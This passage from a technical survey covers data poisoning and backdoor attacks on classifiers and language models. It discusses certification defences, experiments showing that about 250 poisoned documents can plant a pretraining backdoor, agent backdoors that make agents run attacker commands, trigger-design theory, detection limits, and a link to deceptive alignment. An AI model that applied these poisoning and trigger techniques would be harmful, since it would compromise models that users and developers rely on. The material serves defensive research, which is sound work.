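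How many inputs this guarantee covers depends on where plausible rules disagree. Balcan and colleagues show that their learner can keep a guarantee at level η on an input, whatever an attacker with that budget does, exactly when every rule within 2η of the true one gives the input the same label. Two rules are within 2η if they disagree on at most a fraction 2η of the honest examples. No learner with this kind of guarantee can cover more inputs. If a rule within 2η labels the input differently, the attacker can relabel half the examples on which it and the true rule disagree, as nasty noise allows, and the learner can't tell which rule is true.

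For half-spaces through the origin and inputs spread evenly over a ball in k dimensions, the share of inputs without a guarantee is at most about 2πη√k in a large sample, where η is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. With nine dimensions and 1% of the data poisoned, Balcan and colleagues can certify more than 80% of inputs. With a million dimensions and 0.001% poisoned, at most about 6% of inputs lack a guarantee. The VC dimension affects only how large the sample must be before this formula applies. A certificate for a particular input is valid at any sample size.

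For large networks, this method certifies almost nothing. The networks of Zhang and colleagues could fit random labels on 50,000 images, so they can almost certainly fit the honest labels together with either label for one more image. The best rule for each label then fits all the training labels, and the learner has to abstain. A useful guarantee would need a much smaller class of rules that still contains the true one.

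If no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee is weaker. The prediction can then be wrong, but only if every low-error rule in the class is also wrong on that input.

### Certifying the training process

Some methods track how poison could affect the weights during training instead of using voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes bounds on the weights an attacker could produce. In one test, it certified an eye-scan classifier made by training only the last layer of a pretrained network. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy when fewer than 600 scans in each batch of 6,000 were mislabelled. Such bounds tend to loosen as training goes on, according to *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025).

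In December 2025, Taheri and colleagues adapted barrier functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled machine stays out of dangerous states. Here the state is the network's weights, and it is unsafe if test accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. A barrier function assigns a number to every setting of the weights and must meet three conditions:

1. It is zero or negative at all starting weights.
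2. It is positive at all unsafe weights.
3. A training step on poisoned data never takes it from zero or below to a positive value.

Training then can't end in an unsafe state. Nobody can write down such a function for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to act as one, using weights from thousands of poisoned training runs. They then check it on fresh runs. If 600 of these show no violation, they can say with 99.99% confidence that at most 1.5% of runs drawn in the same way would violate the conditions.

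The largest network tested was a ResNet18 with about 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10, an attacker altered 20% of the training images. The method certified 70% test accuracy if no image moved by more than 0.52 in Euclidean distance, and 60% if none moved by more than 0.68. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a distance of 0.52 is a change of less than 0.01 per value. In the sampled runs, accuracy stayed above 70% up to a distance of 0.61 and above 60% up to 0.84.

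This guarantee is much weaker than a vote certificate. It covers average accuracy, so it doesn't protect any single input, and it assumes that the attacker changes images slightly without adding examples or flipping labels. It treats attacks as random draws from the kinds that Taheri and colleagues simulated, but a real attacker could search for an attack for which the guarantee fails. The sampled runs supply only starting and final weights, so the check doesn't cover the steps in between. The CIFAR-10 certificate took 2,600 training runs, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

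## Do attacks on real networks bear the pessimism out?

Some of the pessimism is justified, because attacks on real networks often succeed with very little poison. But the VC dimension d doesn't explain which attacks succeed. An attacker who alters 0.1% of the training images can often make an image classifier mislabel a chosen photograph. With about 250 documents, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model trained on 260 billion tokens. The backdoor result doesn't test the dη bound, because the bound covers random test inputs and a backdoor acts on inputs that contain a trigger the attacker chose.

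### Targeted attacks on ordinary test images

Gao and colleagues tried targeted attacks on five kinds of learner, using the handwritten digits of MNIST.

They could calculate the best attack exactly for one of the five, nearest neighbours. This method labels an image by majority vote among the K most similar training images, so to change the label, the attacker has to replace half as many training images as the winning label's lead. With large K, the method still labelled about 80% of test images correctly when the attacker could replace 100 training images, or 0.17% of the data, so its adversarial risk was about 20%. A larger K made the method more robust but slightly less accurate on clean data.

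Nobody has an efficient way to find the best attack on a neural network. Gao and colleagues tested logistic regression, a small fully connected network and two convolutional networks with a simple attack. It adds as many as 100 copies of the test image, all with the wrong label to which the model gives the highest probability. The three networks had low error on clean data but were less robust than nearest neighbours with large K. Dropout and a penalty on large weights improved the fully connected network's accuracy on clean data but made it do worse under attack.

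Gao and colleagues suggest that models which memorize their data may be more vulnerable. This must be true in the extreme case of a learner that fits every training example. If an attacker plants a copy of a test image with a false label, the learner will give the test image that label too. One planted copy is enough for any test image that doesn't also appear in the honest data, so the adversarial risk is close to 100% at the smallest possible budget. A large d makes such a perfect fit possible, but the damage comes from training a single model to fit all the data. Partition and vote can use the same network and lose only one vote to the planted copy.

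This is only weak evidence that greater accuracy reduces robustness. It comes from five methods on one easy dataset, and the attack is particularly effective against learners that fit their data closely.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more sophisticated attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, but too slightly for a person to notice, and could not change any labels. The attack succeeded only if the network gave the test image one particular wrong label. Xu and colleagues tried all nine wrong labels for each of 100 aeroplane pictures, and trained eight new networks for every combination of picture and label.

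The attack succeeded in 79% of trials, but the rate varied widely. It worked every time for 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and label, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. To find out which pictures were hard to poison, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that these networks got right most consistently, and 94% of the time on the 50 they got right least often.

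Dogs were easier to poison than aeroplanes, so Xu and colleagues used them to test smaller budgets.

| Share of training images altered | Success on the dogs that clean networks got right most often | Success on the dogs they got right least often |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

At the smallest budget, the attacker altered 50 images. Some of the successes in the last column may have little to do with the poison, because clean networks often misclassify those dogs anyway. But adversarial risk counts any wrong label and allows the best possible attack, including one that uses false labels, so the true risk at 0.1% for dogs like those in the middle column is probably well above 26%.

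Gao and colleagues found that more accurate methods were easier to poison, while Xu and colleagues found that images that are easier to classify were harder to poison. These findings are compatible because the first compares learners and the second compares inputs for the same learner. The second finding also fits the lethal dose conjecture, under which the number of poisoned examples an input can withstand is inversely proportional to the number of honest examples needed to learn it. The pattern Xu and colleagues found disappeared on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and they attribute this to the networks not having learned the classes well.

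For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, a budget of 0.1% gives a dη of about 11,000. The guarantee is empty, and the network is in fact vulnerable. But dη is the same for every dog in the table, so it can't be used to tell the easy targets from the hard ones.

### Backdoors in language models

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and teaches the model to misbehave whenever the trigger appears, so the attack doesn't need a particular test input. The largest published experiment on backdoors planted through pretraining data is still the one by Souly and colleagues from October 2025.

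Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds. The poison taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage.

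The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. At every size, the backdoor appeared at about the same point in training, once the model had seen a certain number of poisoned documents.

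Souly and colleagues then checked whether this depended on the attack or the stage of training:

- They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and again success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one somewhat less effective.
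- They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, so that it would comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same pattern.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The later training that turns a language model into an assistant also removed their pretraining backdoors.

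*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October 2026, shows that some backdoors survive later training on clean data. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. For each test prompt with a trigger, they ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if it produced the attacker's command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

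Some attacks need more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with the less effective trigger and the largest model. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the successful attack on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose. The 1.4% figure is uncertain because they trained only one model at the lower dose. But it suggests that the number of documents needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows.

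*SilentCall* (2026) looked for the threshold number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor during fine-tuning, using 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor reliably, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. With about 1,000 or more, most attempts worked. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed. The clean examples also mattered, because they taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. An attacker who used more poisoned examples than clean ones risked a model that misbehaved all the time, which is easy to notice.

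When poisoning aims to make a model worse in general, the harm depends instead on the poisoned share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the increase in perplexity on clean text grows as a power of that share, so a fixed number of bad documents does less harm as the dataset grows. This agrees with the theory of untargeted attackers, whose damage is of order η.

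### Why backdoors don't test the dη bound

Adversarial risk is measured on random clean inputs, which hardly ever contain a rare trigger. If one ordinary input in a trillion contains the trigger, a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on all of those inputs and no others adds one in a trillion to the error rate. The backdoor could work perfectly while adversarial risk stayed close to zero, or fail while that risk was high.

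The bound and the experiments seem to agree on one point, but only by coincidence. At 20 tokens per parameter, each poisoned token adds 1/20 to dη at every model size, if d equals the number of parameters. The bound, like the experiments, then depends only on the amount of poison. When Souly and colleagues trained the same model on half or double the usual data, dη differed by a factor of four between the two, but the attack worked about equally well. In fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean data also made little difference.

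A more likely explanation is that the clean data contains no counterexamples to the poison, though this is an interpretation that the experiments were not designed to test. To change a prediction about an ordinary input, the attacker has to outweigh the clean examples of that input and others like it, and the number of those examples grows with the dataset. A rare trigger phrase has no clean examples, so the attacker only has to supply enough poisoned ones for the model to learn the association. Adding a billion documents without the phrase doesn't add any counterexamples.

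If this is right, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs should grow with the dataset when the trigger is a common phrase. Suppose a phrase occurs in one clean document in a million. A dataset of 100 million documents has about 100 clean examples of it, and one of 10 billion has about 10,000, so the attacker should need far more poisoned documents in the larger dataset.

Souly and colleagues also mention that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could happen to cancel out the diluting effect of more clean data. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in their own experiments more clean data hardly weakened the attack even when the model stayed the same size.

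Theory for simpler models supports the idea that triggers work best where the clean data provide the least information. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies linear models trained on two bell-shaped clouds of points. With squared loss, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports a similar earlier result for normally distributed data, and shows that a single poisoned example is sometimes enough to plant a backdoor.

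Two observations don't fit so neatly. The first is that training on clean text weakens backdoors even though the text doesn't contain the trigger, perhaps because the training changes weights that the backdoor also uses. The second is that some backdoors use patterns that occur in clean data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on image classifiers that relabels ordinary images that satisfy a hidden rule. Unlike conventional backdoors, which rely on internal features that clean images rarely activate, this one relies on features that clean images activate routinely.

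Vote certificates cover inputs with triggers because they hold for any input, but they need too many separate models to be practical for large language models.

### Memorization capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out which learning problems allow a backdoor. It assumes that at least one of the rules the learner can choose from labels all clean inputs correctly, and that the learner picks any of those rules that fits its training data. The attacker takes random examples from one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, and labels them as the other class. The attack succeeds if the learned rule is accurate on clean inputs and wrong on most inputs with the trigger.

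Whether this is possible depends on the memorization capacity, which measures how much a class can learn beyond the true rule. Take k separate sets of inputs and assign each set a label, 0 or 1. The class can memorize these sets if, for every way of assigning the labels, it contains a rule that meets two conditions:

- It gives every input in each set the label assigned to that set.
- It agrees with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1.

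The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. It can't exceed the VC dimension, because picking one input from each set gives k inputs that the class shatters. But it can be much smaller, since the VC dimension doesn't require the rules to also get the clean data right.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the class can memorize at least one set of inputs with a trigger. If the class can memorize k such sets, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

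Two examples show how differently the memorization capacity and the VC dimension, d, can behave. Half-spaces through the origin in a million dimensions have a VC dimension of a million. If the clean data fill a solid region around the origin, any change to the boundary mislabels some clean inputs, so the memorization capacity is zero and this kind of backdoor is impossible. In the other example, inputs are spread evenly along a line, and rules may switch between 0 and 1 up to 100 times. If the true rule switches only twice, the memorization capacity is at least 49, because the learner can use each pair of the 98 remaining switches to make an exception too small to affect its accuracy.

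In the theorem, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, which agrees with the finding that clean data don't dilute a backdoor. The attacker needs at most on the order of d/ε examples, plus a term for the confidence level, to make the learner mislabel all but a fraction ε of inputs with the trigger. This bound doesn't explain why 250 documents are enough, since d/ε is more than 100 billion for a network with 13 billion parameters and ε = 10%. The bound also grows with the size of the model, while the measured number of documents didn't.

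### Why a wide margin may not help

A wide margin between the classes limits targeted poisoning of ordinary inputs, but a backdoor can avoid the margin altogether by using input dimensions that the clean data leave unused. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are nearly always black, so a linear rule can give one of them any weight without changing its predictions on clean images. If the attacker makes that pixel white in the poisoned images and labels them all 7, the learner can fit them by giving the pixel a large weight, and the rule will then classify any image with that pixel white as a 7.

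Manoj and Blum show that the memorization capacity here is at least k − s, however wide the margin. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the data don't use, because in a space with enough dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the ones in use. They prove that a random trigger works if k is at least of the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin and δ the probability of failure. With s = 100, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, that is about 92,000 dimensions, ignoring constants. A random trigger of length 1 then moves an input by only about 0.03 within the directions used by the clean data, too little to carry it across the true boundary.

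Choosing the widest possible margin on the poisoned data doesn't prevent this. Suppose the clean inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin with a margin of 0.1, and the trigger moves an input by 1 in a direction the clean inputs don't use. A half-space tilted towards that direction fits both the clean and the poisoned examples with a margin of about 0.067, so the poisoned dataset still looks well separated.

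A margin does help against small triggers. If the trigger can move an input by only 0.1 in this example, the half-space has to tilt much further to fit the poison, and its margin can fall to about 0.009. More generally, Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger moves inputs by no more than the margin γ, and the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no half-space fits the whole set with a margin of γ. Someone who knows what the margin should be can therefore tell that something is wrong, but not which examples are poisoned.

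They extend this to other classes. A learner who knows which triggers are possible can look for a rule that labels every training example correctly no matter which trigger is applied. If no rule comes close, the data are probably poisoned. This search can be very slow, and a defender rarely has a complete list of possible triggers.

### Detecting a backdoor when it is triggered

A defender may not need to remove a backdoor if they can recognize the inputs that set it off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game for any class of functions that output 0 or 1:

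1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

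The attacker may alter the function in any way, not only by poisoning data. The defender can see the whole function and run it on as many random inputs as they like.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender loses with a probability proportional to dε, up to the 50% expected from random guessing. The defender can therefore detect alterations reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, which means the altered function almost never differs from the original.

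The defence is a version of partition and vote. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the received function, and trains a new model on them. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs, and the new models vote on the suspicious input. If the vote differs from the function's output on that input, the defender reports a backdoor.

Suppose the defender received f*. A sample of 1/(5ε) inputs includes one on which f* differs from f with probability at most 1/5. In all other cases, the labels are exactly those that f would have given, so the new model learns from clean data. With the one-inclusion graph algorithm, its prediction for a random input is wrong with probability at most about 5dε. The vote can fail only if at least half the models are wrong, so one of two things must happen:

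- At least a quarter of the samples include an input on which the functions differ. The expected share is at most a fifth and the samples are independent, so this becomes extremely unlikely as the number of models grows.
- At least a quarter of the models would be wrong about x* even with labels from f. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most 4 × 5dε = 20dε.

If the defender received f, a false alarm occurs only if at least half the models are wrong, which has probability at most 10dε. The two cases are equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 15dε of the time. With d = 11 and ε = 0.01%, this bound is about 1.7%.

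The lower bound again uses a shattered set. Each of d − 1 inputs has probability ε, one more input has the remaining probability, and each label is set by a coin toss. If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker changes only its label. A random labelling with one label reversed is still random, so the defender can only guess, and loses at least ε(d − 1)/2 of the time, or 0.05% in the example.

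For a large network, this condition is easier to meet than the one for poisoning. When d is 13 billion, a 99% guarantee requires f* to differ from f on fewer than about one input in 20 trillion, which a backdoor with a rare trigger phrase could easily satisfy. The proof also works with a real learning curve in place of the VC bound. If models trained on a million examples of the original function's answers are wrong on 1% of new inputs, the defender loses at most about 3% of the time against any backdoor that affects fewer than one input in five million.

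The theorem's weak point is that the attacker in its game must build a backdoor around a randomly chosen ordinary input, like the loan applicant who needs approval for one particular application. Someone who plants a trigger phrase chooses it in advance and picks one that almost never occurs in ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't cover this attacker, because its guarantee relies on the new models being accurate on a typical input, and an input containing such a rare phrase isn't typical.

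Some such assumption is necessary. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, which has d = 1. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input. They could do no better than guess, even though f and f* differ on only two inputs.

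In practice, training new models on a suspect model's answers might still remove an attacker's chosen trigger, since ordinary inputs wouldn't contain it. But in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, image classifiers passed their backdoor on to new models trained only on the classifiers' answers to clean images.

The four researchers did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is interested in AI systems that might behave well in training and badly later. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC doubts that the defence would work against such systems. A system of this kind would respond to signs that training was over, which are not random inputs, and a new model trained from scratch might develop the same problem.

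Detection can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and each test halves the share of random inputs that get that far. If a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input goes through 30 or more tests less than once in a million times. Suppose f* differs from f on fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰. The two trees together must then apply more than 60 tests to the trigger, because otherwise they would disagree on too many inputs. The original tree, f, almost certainly applies fewer than 30 of them, so f* must apply more than 30. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the tests, without training anything.

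For richer classes, such as all circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their construction requires the attacker to write the function directly and scramble its code. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted only through training labels lack this protection if the defender can efficiently learn the kind of rule the trigger follows.
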